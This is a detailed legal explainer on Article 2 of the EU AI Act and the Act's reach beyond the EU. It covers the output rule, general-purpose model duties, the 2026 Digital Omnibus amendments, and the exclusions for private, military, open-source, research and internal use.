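# Who the EU AI Act applies to: Article 2 and the Act's reach beyond the EU

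## Who does the Act cover, and what ties them to the EU?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a short list of practices, sets heavy requirements for "high-risk" systems such as hiring and credit-scoring software, and requires some disclosure from the makers and users of chatbots and deepfakes. Developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, have separate duties. Large language models are one example. Most other AI carries no extra obligations, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Act. Article 2 determines who has to comply. Its first paragraph lists seven groups, and the other twelve paragraphs mostly make exceptions or deal with the Act's relation to other laws.

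The EU first amended the Act in July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, rewrote parts of Article 2 and postponed the high-risk rules. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The list of seven groups did not change, but any copy of Article 2 that ends at paragraph 12 is out of date.

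### The definitions behind Article 2

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* reproduces the amended text together with the definitions from Article 3 on which it depends. An AI system is a machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce a result, for example a prediction, a recommendation, a decision or a piece of text. Four further terms do most of the work.

A **provider** is any person, company or public body that builds an AI system or general-purpose AI model, or has one built, and places it on the market, or puts the system into service, under its own name or trademark. The definition applies even if the system or model is free. A retailer that commissions a chatbot from a contractor and launches it under its own brand is therefore a provider.

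A **deployer** is a person, company, authority or other body using an AI system under its authority, except in a personal non-professional activity.

**Placing on the market** means making a system or model available on the EU market for the first time. *Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines "making available" as supplying it, paid or free, for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity.

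**Putting into service** means supplying an AI system for first use directly to a deployer, or for the provider's own use, in the EU and for its intended purpose. The definition does not require commercial activity, and it covers software used only within the organisation that developed it. A German employer that writes its own tool for ranking applicants and starts using it becomes both the provider and the deployer of that system.

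### The seven groups

| Article 2(1) | Who | Link to the EU | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Providers | They place a system or model on the EU market, or put a system into service in the EU; their own seat is irrelevant | A Canadian firm licenses exam-grading software to a French university |
| (b) | Deployers in the EU | They have an establishment or are located in the EU | A Spanish bank scores loan applicants with AI |
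| (c) | Providers and deployers in third countries (countries outside the EU) | Someone uses the system's output in the EU | A contractor in India ranks candidates for a client in Lisbon |
| (d) | Importers and distributors | Importers are in the EU and place a system with a foreign firm's name on its market; distributors supply a system on that market | A Dutch wholesaler brings in a Korean tutoring system |
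| (e) | Product manufacturers | They place an AI system on the EU market, or put it into service there, with their product and under their own name | A Japanese company sells a surgical robot with its own-brand AI |
| (f) | Authorised representatives of providers without an EU establishment | They have an EU establishment and act there for the provider | A Dublin consultancy holds a mandate from a Korean developer |
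| (g) | Affected persons | They are in the EU | A loan applicant in Warsaw |

The Act covers providers, distributors and manufacturers because of what they supply in the EU, wherever they have their headquarters. Deployers under point (b), importers, representatives and affected persons have to be in the EU themselves. Point (c), the output rule, requires neither a sale nor a presence in the EU.

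The Act does not yet apply in Norway. Teige's *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* (2026) found that the government was still preparing its AI law in November. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein take part in the single market through the European Economic Area, and Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026) described the whole area as lagging far behind the EU in August.

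### One hiring tool, from California to Leipzig

Suppose a US firm sells software that ranks job applicants. An Irish company imports it, and a German employer uses it to fill jobs at a warehouse in Leipzig.

The US firm is a provider under point (a), even if it has no office, staff or server in Europe, because the software is on the EU market under its name. The Irish company is an importer under point (d). The two definitions overlap, since provider and importer each "place" the system on the market, although only one supply can be the first. The sensible reading is that the US firm remains the provider. An importer by definition handles a system that bears somebody else's name, and the category would make little sense if using an importer released the foreign developer from its duties.

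Point (b) covers the German employer as a deployer because it is in Germany. If the employer had subscribed on the US firm's website, the Irish company would not be involved, but the US firm and the employer would be covered as before. Point (f) covers any representative the US firm appoints in the EU, and point (g) covers the applicants, who have rights but no duties. The Act covers everyone in this chain without relying on the output rule. Point (e) does not apply because the software is not supplied as part of a manufacturer's product.

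Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) notes that Article 25(1) can pass obligations on to distributors, importers and deployers. For example, an importer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own brand on it. If the Irish company did that, the US firm would no longer be the provider of that particular system. The Digital Omnibus specifies that the original provider must still give the new one technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, which a company selling software to rank job applicants can hardly do.

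The tool is almost certainly high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software as an example. Mayer Brown reports that, under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, a tool that filters and ranks candidates is high-risk if its scores are the main input to the decision, but one that only flags discriminatory wording in a job advert is not. The classification depends heavily on how the provider describes the system, because its "intended purpose" is taken from its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Under the draft, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses.

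### General-purpose AI models

The hiring tool may well run on a language model from another company, and the link to the EU is narrower for models. Point (a) covers general-purpose AI models only when a provider places them on the EU market. "Putting into service" and the output rule apply only to systems. A model that nobody has placed on the EU market is therefore outside the Act as a model, even if people in Europe read text it produced.

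The Act's rules for models apply even to a developer that sells only a finished product built on its own model. Recital 97 says that once a provider's AI system containing its own model is available on the market or in service, "that model should be considered to be placed on the market". Recitals are numbered paragraphs in the preamble that help to interpret the articles but cannot override them. The duties for models then apply on top of those for systems, so a company that offers the public a chatbot built on its own model has both sets of duties, even if it never licenses the model to anyone.

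The Commission set out what else it counts in July 2025, in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The text of the guidelines, which the European Commission (2025) adopted after a public consultation, gives nine examples. Six concern the model itself. A developer places it on the market by first making it available in the EU

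- in a software library or package,
- through an application programming interface (API), the connection by which other programs call the model,
- in a public repository for download,
- as a physical copy,
- through a cloud service, or
- as a copy on a customer's own infrastructure.

Two more examples concern a model inside a product, either a chatbot on a website or an app in an app store. The ninth covers certain internal uses by a developer that releases nothing. When someone uploads a model to another party's repository, the uploader remains the provider, not the host. When a consortium has a model built, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator.

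A Californian developer might license a model to a company in Singapore, which builds it into a customer-service agent and sells the agent in Italy. In the Commission's view, the model reaches the EU market when the agent does, and the Californian developer is the model's provider even though it has sold nothing in Europe itself. The developer can avoid this by forbidding, "in a clear and unequivocal way", any supply or use of the model in the EU, whether alone or built into a system meant for that market. If the Singaporean company then sells the agent in Italy anyway, it becomes the provider of the model as well as of the agent.

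The Commission's reason is that every general-purpose model in use in the EU should comply with the Act, and without such a rule a contract clause could leave a model with no responsible provider. But the solution is hard to reconcile with Article 3, which defines a provider as someone who develops a model or has one developed, because the company in Singapore did neither. The company may also be unable to meet a provider's obligations. A model provider has to document the training and testing process and publish a summary of the training content, and a licensee often knows little about either. The European Commission's summary page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describes the guidelines as not legally binding, though they will guide enforcement. The EU's Court of Justice could read the definition more strictly.

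The Commission treats a company that adapts a general-purpose model as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale danger that the Act associates with the most advanced models). As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model. A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it used for the change. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the modified one counts as carrying it too,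 and the company must notify the Commission and meet the duties for models of that class. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently be large enough to exceed the threshold, so a firm that fine-tunes a language model on old CVs will normally be the provider of a hiring system but not of a new model.

### Products that the Act covers only in part

AI can also be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws in two sections. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The Digital Omnibus narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude software used only for convenience, performance or non-safety quality control, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

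What follows from the classification depends on the section. Toys, radio equipment and medical devices come under laws in Section A, and for them the high-risk rules apply in full. Motor vehicles, civil aviation and rail come under Section B, where the amended Article 2(2) switches off nearly everything. Only these provisions remain:

- Article 6(1), the classification rule itself;
- Article 60a, new in 2026, which lets member states permit tests in real-world conditions;
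- Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other EU laws and also contain transitional and review clauses;
- Articles 57 to 59, on supervised test environments known as regulatory sandboxes, but only so far as the sector's own law has taken over the Act's high-risk requirements.

The maker of an automatic braking system will follow the AI requirements in vehicle law once the EU has added them. As worded, Article 2(2) limits the Act only for systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), so a voice assistant in the same car that has no safety role is still subject to the Act's ordinary transparency rules.

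The Digital Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so a manufacturer of industrial robots will find its AI duties in the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Commission has to add those duties through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The high-risk rules for products start on the same day, so there will be no gap if the Commission meets its deadline.

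Industries that stayed in Section A got a smaller concession, the new Article 2(13). Where a product law already gives equivalent or higher protection, the Commission may limit overlapping duties under Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the Act, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall. It must adopt the necessary delegated acts by 2 August 2027, and either the Parliament or the Council can block them. Article 2(13) does not reduce any duties until those acts exist. It also does not cover Article 26, which contains the main duties of deployers, so a hospital using an AI diagnostic device cannot expect relief from it even if the device's manufacturer gets some.

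### Being in scope and having duties now

Article 2 has applied since 2 February 2025, but most of the duties it leads to start later.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Scope, definitions, AI literacy and the eight original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 (by 2 August 2027 for models already on the market) |
| Transparency duties for chatbots, deepfakes and other generated content | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for machine-readable marking by generative systems already on the market) |
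| Ninth prohibition, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems under Annex III (hiring, credit, education and others) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I (products) | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, the German employer is already in scope but has few duties. It may not use emotion recognition on its staff, except for medical or safety reasons, and it must take measures to support its employees' AI literacy. The Digital Omnibus softened the literacy duty. From 2 December 2027, the employer will also have to follow the provider's instructions, assign a person to oversee the tool and tell affected workers about it. From the same date, the US firm will need a conformity assessment and an entry in the EU database. If another company supplies the underlying language model, that company may have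 had duties since August 2025, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026.

Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system that was on the EU market or in service before the relevant start date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. One unit is enough, so if the US firm lawfully sells a single copy in the EU in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model for years, and the German employer can buy it in 2029 without either of them taking on the high-risk duties. The prohibitions still apply, and providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is hard to predict how much this will protect software, because vendors update their products constantly and the Digital Omnibus does not define a significant change in design.

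## When does the Act reach a company that sells nothing in the EU?

Suppose the German employer doesn't buy the hiring software but instead sends its applicants' CVs to a recruitment firm in India. The firm runs them through an AI system on its own computers and sends back a ranked list. Nobody has supplied or used an AI system in the EU. Without a special rule, the Act would cover neither the Indian firm nor the developer of its system, and any EU company could avoid the requirements for high-risk systems by sending the work outside the EU.

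The Act can reach a company that sells nothing in the EU through Article 2(1)(c), the output rule. This rule covers providers and deployers outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union" (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Act does not define "used".

The European Commission's *Recital 22* page explains the rule and gives an example much like the one above. An EU company hires a contractor in a country outside the EU for a task that a high-risk AI system will perform. The contractor's system processes data lawfully collected in the EU and sends back the result. According to the recital, the Act covers such cases to stop companies from circumventing it and to protect people in the EU.

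"Provider" in point (c) has to include a company that placed an AI system on the market or put it into service outside the EU. Under a strict reading of the Act's definitions, a developer that has done neither in the EU is not a provider, so point (c) could never apply to it. But recital 22 expressly extends the Act to systems that nobody has placed on the market, put into service or used in the EU.

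Oddly, the employer is also not a deployer if nobody uses the system in the EU, as the recital assumes, and the duties fall on the contractor and the developer. A regulator could argue that the contractor was acting under the employer's authority, which would make the employer a deployer under point (b).

### "Is used" or "intended to be used"?

The article applies where the output "is used" in the EU, while Recital 22 limits the rule to output "intended to be used in the Union". The difference matters when output reaches the EU without the knowledge of the company that produced it. It doesn't affect the recruitment firm in India, which knows where its client is.

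The article in the Commission's 2021 proposal used the words "is used". In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to change this to "intended to be used in the Union" (Amendment 146, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database). The Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated the final text in closed meetings known as trilogues. That text has the Commission's wording in the article and the Parliament's in the recital. Bartylla's *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It* says only that this happened "for whatever reason".

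Both sides can use this history. The negotiators had seen the word "intended" and left it out of the article, which suggests that they did not want intent to be a condition. But they kept the word in the recital, which is hard to explain if it was meant to have no effect.

Recitals cannot override the articles, and Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, points out that they cannot create rights or duties. But an intent requirement would narrow a duty, not create one, and a court could reach that result by interpreting "used" in the light of the recital. The dispute is over whether this would still be interpretation or would add a condition that the legislators left out.

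### The literal reading

Hickman and Harper, two lawyers at White & Case, tested the article's wording in *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024), using the example of a logo. A British design company uses a commercial AI image generator to make a logo for a customer in Morocco. The customer later opens an office in France and uses the logo there. The design company is a deployer, the logo is "content", which the Act counts as output, and the customer is using it in the EU. On a literal reading, the Act applies to the design company even though it didn't know the logo would be used in France.

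The designer could not have prevented this even with a contract that forbade any use of the logo in the EU, because a customer who broke the contract would still have brought the designer within the Act. Hickman and Harper concluded that practically every provider or deployer in the world risks being covered because of things it does not control. They did not regard the point as settled, and advised companies outside the EU to be cautious until regulators or courts clarified it.

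The literal reading, under which the Act applies even if the operator didn't know the result would be used in the EU, is easier to defend than the logo example suggests. An applicant wrongly rejected by a foreign system suffers the same harm whether or not the operator knew, and if the Act covered only contractors that knew, they would have a reason not to ask. The literal reading works much less well for providers. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) points out that developers would have to anticipate, while building a system, whether anyone will later use its results in the EU. The requirements for high-risk systems cover areas such as training data, logging and human oversight, which are difficult to address after someone else has sent a result to the EU.

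### Requiring intent

Many summaries of the Act assume that intent is necessary. The law firm Faegre Drinker, in *EU AI Act high risk systems European Commission issues draft guidelines*, tells US companies to check their position if they have outputs "intended for use in the EU". Yusifli (2024), in *The 'Bouncing Ball' Effect of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, likewise says that a foreign employer comes under the Act if it intends to use an AI system on workers in the EU.

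This resolves the logo case but leaves open whose intention counts and how to prove it. Bartylla thinks it cannot be the provider's, because providers generally do not care where the output ends up. He looks instead to the deployer or private user of the system, and would accept knowledge as enough. He doubts that many of them would use output in the EU without knowing it. That is probably true when the person running the system also uses the output, but in the logo case one person runs the system and another uses the output.

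An authority could often tell which market a company meant to serve from the documents that determine a system's "intended purpose". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that a provider cannot rule out high-risk uses in its terms of service while its marketing promotes them. If authorities treated the output rule in the same way, a "not for use in the EU" clause would give little protection to a company that advertised to European clients.

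### Bartylla's test

Bartylla, a doctoral researcher in Marburg, focuses on what it means to use output in a particular place. One situation he considers is "AI-outsourcing", the case in recital 22, where someone abroad runs the system and passes the output to a client. He would ask whether handing over the system instead of the output would have placed the system on the EU market. If so, the client's use of the output counts as use in the EU.

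"AI-offshoring" is harder. Here the company that wants the output runs the system itself, but in a third country. One of his examples is a foreign head office that evaluates applications for a job in the EU. Another is a foreign dating app with users in the EU whose matching algorithm relies on a prohibited kind of biometric categorisation. For these cases he proposes a test in three steps:

1. If the system controls a physical environment, the output is used where that environment is, and nowhere else.
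2. If another EU law already covers the activity and addresses essentially similar risks, the output is used in the EU only when the activity falls within the territorial scope of that law. For hiring this could be anti-discrimination law, for credit it could be banking law, and for anything involving personal data it could be the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).
3. If neither applies, the output is used where the person affected is. Bartylla expects this to matter mainly for systems with transparency duties and for AI in arbitration, and he accepts that it makes the Act's reach very broad there.

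The second step matters most, and Bartylla's main reason for it is that EU legislators have already balanced protection against cross-border trade in those other laws. EU banking rules, for example, do not cover a relationship with a foreign bank that the customer alone initiated. He sees no evidence that the AI Act was meant to change these compromises. Companies would also find a familiar rule easier to predict than one undefined phrase covering every kind of AI.

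The test is weaker when several laws with different territorial limits cover the same activity. A bank that scores a loan applicant is subject to both banking law and the GDPR, and the test does not specify which prevails if only one of them applies to the foreign lender. Article 2 also does not refer to these laws as a measure of where output is used. A court could adopt the test as a sensible way to interpret "used", but the wording alone does not imply it.

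### Do "affected persons" extend the Act's reach?

A simpler test would be whether the system affects somebody in the EU. The Austrian regulator RTR describes the Act in roughly this way in its *FAQ*, where it says that companies outside the EU come under the Act if individuals in the EU "are affected by" their AI systems. Article 2(1)(g) might seem to support this, because it lists "affected persons that are located in the Union".

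Bartylla argues that point (g) is not a separate ground for covering companies. The Parliament introduced it as Amendment 149, which required someone to have placed the system on the market or put it into service within the EU. The amendment therefore assumed that the Act already applied for another reason. The final text dropped that condition, but Bartylla finds no sign of a change in policy. He also notes that points (a) and (c) expressly mention providers in third countries, while point (g) does not. He argues that if the location of the affected person decided every case under the output rule, the Act would in effect gain the extra ground that the Parliament's text excluded.

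His conclusion is convincing, and the output rule in point (c) also supports it. The Act would hardly need that rule if an effect on one person in the EU were enough to cover a foreign company. The drafting history is less helpful, because the same negotiators removed "intended" from the Parliament's version of point (c) and the condition from its version of point (g). Anyone who treats the first removal as deliberate has to explain why the second was not.

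### A limit for careful providers

Bartylla would also protect some providers whose output is used in the EU. The person using the output triggers the rule, but most of the burden falls on the provider. He considers this disproportionate, and so contrary to Article 52(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, if the provider has done everything reasonable to keep its output out of the EU, for example by building warnings into the system.

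The Commission already allows something similar for general-purpose AI models. Their developers can stay outside the Act by clearly forbidding the models' supply or use in the EU, but the Commission has not extended this to the output of AI systems. Bartylla's limit also covers only providers, so the logo designer, a deployer, would need a court to extend it to deployers.

### Four cases

| Case | Literal reading | Intent required | Bartylla's test |
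|---|---|---|---|
| A firm in Lagos scores loan applicants for a bank in Lisbon | In scope: the bank uses the scores in the EU | In scope: the firm knows who its client is | In scope: supplying the system to the bank would have placed it on the EU market |
| A head office in Chicago screens applicants for a job in Madrid | Unclear: the job is in the EU, but the recruiters use the ranking in Chicago | Probably in scope: the company is deliberately filling a job in the EU | In scope if EU anti-discrimination or data-protection law covers the hiring, which is likely |
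| A British designer makes a logo for a Moroccan customer, who later uses it in France | In scope | Out of scope: the designer did not know | Probably out of scope: supplying the image tool to a customer in Morocco would not have placed it on the EU market |
| AI controls the cooling of a server farm outside the EU that serves EU users | Out of scope: the commands take effect abroad | Out of scope: nobody intends to use the commands in the EU | Out of scope: the physical environment is abroad |

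Outsourced credit scoring is in scope on every reading, so a company doing that kind of work for EU clients has no reason to wait for the dispute to be settled. The Chicago case is harder to decide only if everything happens in Chicago. Once the head office sends its shortlist to a manager in Madrid, someone is using the output in the EU, in the ordinary sense of "using".

The server farm example shows a drawback of following the wording. A failure in the cooling system could cut off a service that people in the EU depend on, and the system may well be of a high-risk type, since Annex III includes AI that manages critical digital infrastructure. RTR's description would cover the system, but none of the three readings does.

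### What coverage costs

A company can be in scope and still have little to do. The European Commission's FAQ on the Act says that 85% of AI systems carry no extra obligations, an estimate made when the Commission was preparing the proposal. A logo is not a deepfake, so the designer would have nothing to disclose. At most, it would have the softened duty to support its staff's AI literacy. The example is good evidence that the wording is too broad, though the wording would burden the designer very little.

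The developer of the image generator is in a different position. CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements* explains that providers must add machine-readable markings to AI-generated content. A developer that sells its tool in the EU already has this duty. On the literal reading, a developer that sells only in Britain would also have it because a customer's customer opened an office in France.

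The literal reading has greater consequences for high-risk systems. Suppose a Brazilian company sells credit-scoring software only to Brazilian banks, and one of them forwards a few scores to its branch in Lisbon. Under the literal reading, the developer would have to put the software through a conformity assessment from December 2027. An intent requirement, or Bartylla's limit for careful providers, could spare the developer this requirement.

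### How the GDPR handles the same problem

The GDPR also applies to companies outside the EU, but under Article 3(2) this depends on what the company is doing. It covers a foreign company that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. To count as offering services under recital 23 of the GDPR, the company has to envisage offering them to people in at least one member state, so a visit to its website by somebody in Vienna is not necessarily enough.

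Hickman and Harper see this as the main contrast with the AI Act. A company can usually tell whether it is seeking European customers or tracking people in Europe, and can stop. Under a literal output rule, it would have to know what every recipient does with its results. An intent requirement would bring the two laws closer. Bartylla's test goes further by applying the GDPR's limits wherever that law covers the activity. A company subject to the GDPR still needs to check the AI Act separately, because output can matter under the AI Act even if it contains no personal data.

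### No official answer yet

In *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, an October study of four African countries, Okoro and Radeljić (2026) found little official guidance on how the rule works in practice. They list several unresolved situations: incidental access to output, secondary use, dashboards that a whole corporate group can see, and output that passes through a human reviewer. They argue that human review does not necessarily take the output outside the rule, because a person can still use it to inform a decision. They recommend that companies record where their output goes, who can see it and which decisions it influences.

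The Commission's recent publications deal mainly with other matters. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk. Its guidelines on prohibited practices give the "use" of an AI system a broad meaning, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), but that passage concerns use of the system, not of its output. The paper also applies the output rule to developers whose staff in the EU receive results from an unreleased system abroad, but that is a question of internal deployment.

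Okoro and Radeljić cite no court decision on the output rule, and neither does Bartylla. Courts have had little opportunity to rule on it, because it will matter most for high-risk systems, and the duties that apply to those systems have not started yet.

### Training a model abroad

The Act also reaches conduct outside the EU, regardless of output, when a company supplies a general-purpose AI model in the EU but trained it elsewhere.

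Under EU copyright law, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the rights holder has opted out. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires model providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting those opt-outs. Recital 106 extends this to providers that did the mining outside the EU, so that developers don't gain an advantage in the European market by training their models in a country with weaker copyright rules.

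Quintais, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, objects that copyright is territorial, meaning that the law of the country where the copying takes place decides whether it is lawful. In an example he borrows from the legal scholar Alexander Peukert, a company does all its data mining in Japan, where the rules are more permissive, and then releases the model in the EU. A European rights holder who had opted out sues. It is uncertain whether an EU court could hear the case. If it did, it would have to judge the training under Japanese law, and the company would probably win.

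Defenders of recital 106 answer that it sets a condition for entering the EU market, much as a toy made in Japan must meet European safety standards to be sold in the EU. On their view, it does not regulate copying in Japan. Quintais replies that the condition appears only in a recital. Article 53 requires compliance with EU copyright law, which does not apply to copying in Japan. He also rejects the argument that training and release form a single process linked to the EU, because copyright law treats copying a work and making a trained model available as separate acts.

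A compromise would apply the duty only when a developer copies from websites on servers in the EU. Quintais doubts this would work, because websites often store copies on servers around the world, and the EU's Court of Justice has refused to base jurisdiction on a server whose location is uncertain.

His argument about recitals is strong, but the article also gives the other side some support. It requires providers to respect opt-outs expressed under EU law, and a publisher can express one on its website wherever the company copying the site is. The EU can require a developer to honour that opt-out without claiming that EU copyright law governs the copying. The same strict view of recitals would also hurt foreign companies under the output rule, because the main support for an intent requirement there is a recital.

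The Lisbon Council, the think tank that published Quintais's paper, received funding for the project from Meta and Google, which both develop such models. Quintais states that he worked independently. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) reported his proposal that legislators delete the recital.

Even if recital 106 is effective, ignoring it is not copyright infringement. A rights holder could complain to the Commission's AI Office but could not sue under the Act. The Commission could fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Quintais thinks a fine would be unreasonable for a company that had followed the copyright law of the country where it trained its model.

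## What does Article 2 leave out?

Six later paragraphs of Article 2 exclude certain users, authorities, purposes, licences and research from the Act, even when a person or company meets one of the tests in Article 2(1). Most of these exclusions are narrower than they look. The two for research are the most disputed because they may cover powerful models that AI developers use internally without releasing them.

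### Private users and "nudification" apps

Article 2(10), in the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, exempts individuals who use AI in a "purely personal non-professional activity" from the obligations of deployers. A tenant who asks a chatbot to draft a complaint to her landlord has no duties under the Act, but a freelance translator who uses one on a client's contract is a deployer.

The word "purely" in Article 2 suggests that somebody who mixes private and paid work in one activity is not exempt. But Article 3's definition of a deployer excludes personal non-professional use without requiring it to be "purely" personal, so such a person could argue that they were never a deployer.

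The exclusion does not apply to providers. The Digital Omnibus added a ban, applicable from 2 December 2026, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. In its preamble, the European Parliament and Council explained how the ban applies to each party. A provider may not supply a system intended to produce such material. Nor may it supply an ordinary image generator if people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with it and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions, such as training the system to refuse, filtering its output or detecting abuse. A deployer breaks the ban only by intentionally using a system to make such material, for example by getting round the safeguards of a lawful product.

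Suppose that, with the ban in force, a student uses a nudification app at home to make a fake nude of a classmate. The app's developer breaks the Act by offering it in the EU, wherever the developer is based. The student doesn't break it, because a private user is neither a provider nor a deployer. Someone who made the same picture for a paying customer would be acting professionally and would break the ban. The student may still have committed a crime, since the preamble does not rule out prosecution under criminal law. The classmate can also use whatever remedies national law gives her to protect her image, privacy and dignity.

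### Foreign police and courts

Article 2(4) exempts international organisations and public authorities in non-EU countries if they use AI as part of cooperation or agreements with the EU or a member state on law enforcement and judicial matters, and if they provide adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. Without this exemption, a foreign police force could come under the output rule just by helping a European one. Under Recital 22, the exemption can also cover bodies that a foreign state entrusts with specific tasks in support of this cooperation, which might include a private forensic laboratory.

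Suppose police in Toronto use face recognition on a photograph of a robbery suspect and send the match to police in Rotterdam. The output rule would cover the Toronto force on any reading, because the force knows where its output is going. Article 2(4) exempts the force if the cooperation agreement contains adequate safeguards. The authorities that supervise law enforcement under the Act have to assess those safeguards.

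The Rotterdam police did not run the system and may not be its deployer. But under recital 22 they "remain accountable" for ensuring that their use of the match complies with EU law, including the EU's data-protection rules for police. The software's location in Canada would not excuse a wrongful arrest.

On a literal reading of the output rule, the Act could cover the company that sold the software to Toronto even though it exempts the company's customer. Article 2(4) names only authorities and international organisations, and selling a product to the police is probably not a task that the state has entrusted to the seller. An intent requirement would usually exclude the vendor.

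The exemption is also limited to law enforcement and justice. A foreign education ministry that sends AI-graded exam results to a university in Vienna cannot rely on it, however good its safeguards are.

### Military systems in civilian hands

Article 2(3) leaves member states' powers over national security untouched, whoever does the work for them. It also excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone supplies or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies. Systems that nobody has supplied in the EU are also excluded if people in the EU use their output exclusively for those purposes. A company in Virginia that uses AI to analyse satellite images for the Polish army is therefore outside the Act, although its output goes to Poland.

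Article 2 leaves out military systems only if they are used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. Under recital 24, even temporary use for law enforcement, public security, civilian or humanitarian purposes brings a military system within the Act. Whoever puts it to the new use has to ensure that it complies, unless it already does. Suppose an army lends drones with face-recognition software to a city's police for a weekend to watch a demonstration. The police could hardly comply, because Article 5 bans them from using live face recognition in public places except for a few narrow purposes.

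If the army lent the drones to a rescue service to look for flood victims, the rescue service would have to work out whether the system was high-risk and, if so, make it comply with the Act. This might be very difficult without the manufacturer's help. The manufacturer has no duties under the Act if it supplied the drones only for military use. If it also marketed them to police or rescue services, it must comply from the start, although the army's own use stays outside the Act. When an army adopts a civilian system, that military use is also excluded.

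The boundary will be hardest to draw in counter-terrorism, where an intelligence service and a police force may share one system. Recital 24 treats law enforcement as a separate purpose from national security, so a provider that supplies a system for both purposes should expect the Act to apply.

### Open-source systems

Article 2(12) excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The exclusion does not cover systems that somebody places on the market or puts into service as high-risk systems, or systems that fall under Article 5 (prohibited practices) or Article 50 (transparency). An open-source program that sorts holiday photographs by location is exempt, but an open-source CV-ranking tool, nudification app or chatbot is not.

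The open-source exclusion in Article 2(12) removes few duties. Developers must still follow the rules on high-risk systems, prohibited practices and transparency, which contain nearly all the Act's duties for AI systems. For other systems, the exclusion mainly removes the duty to support staff's AI literacy. It also refers only to AI systems. Open-source general-purpose models have a separate exemption in Article 53(2), which removes some documentation duties but does not apply to models with systemic risk.

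### Research, before and after release

Two exclusions apply to research. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output. One likely example is an AI model that Google DeepMind built with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute to simulate how a fruit fly walks and flies. Under recital 25, other AI systems remain subject to the Act even when people do research with them, so the Act still applies to a commercial chatbot that a biologist uses to plan an experiment.

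Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on an AI system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service, even if the aim is a commercial product. A company can test a new hiring tool on old CVs without coming under the Act, though it must still follow other EU law, such as the GDPR. Once it tries the tool on applicants for real jobs, it may be testing in real-world conditions, which Article 2(8) expressly does not exclude. The Act has separate rules for such tests. These rules originally covered only the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring, but the Digital Omnibus extended them to AI in products.

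### Models that never leave the company

AI developers often use a model themselves before they release it, and sometimes they never release it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its public launch. Internal deployment can involve a company's most capable models, and one of its main uses is helping to develop the next generation of AI. The Act never mentions it by name, whereas California's Senate Bill 53 expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use.

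Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, finds four routes by which the Act could cover it.

1. **Putting into service.** The definition includes supply for the provider's "own use in the Union". A developer that gives staff in its EU offices access to an internal system fits this wording, wherever its headquarters are.
2. **Placing on the market.** This requires supply for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", which need not mean a sale. The Commission's general guide to EU product rules refers to a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation law includes use in a trader's own business.
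3. **Deployers in the EU.** The definition of a deployer makes no exception for a system's own developer. Staff in Europe could therefore bring internal use within the Act even if the company built the system elsewhere.
4. **Output used in the EU.** A developer might run a research system abroad and send its results to colleagues in Europe, who then use them.

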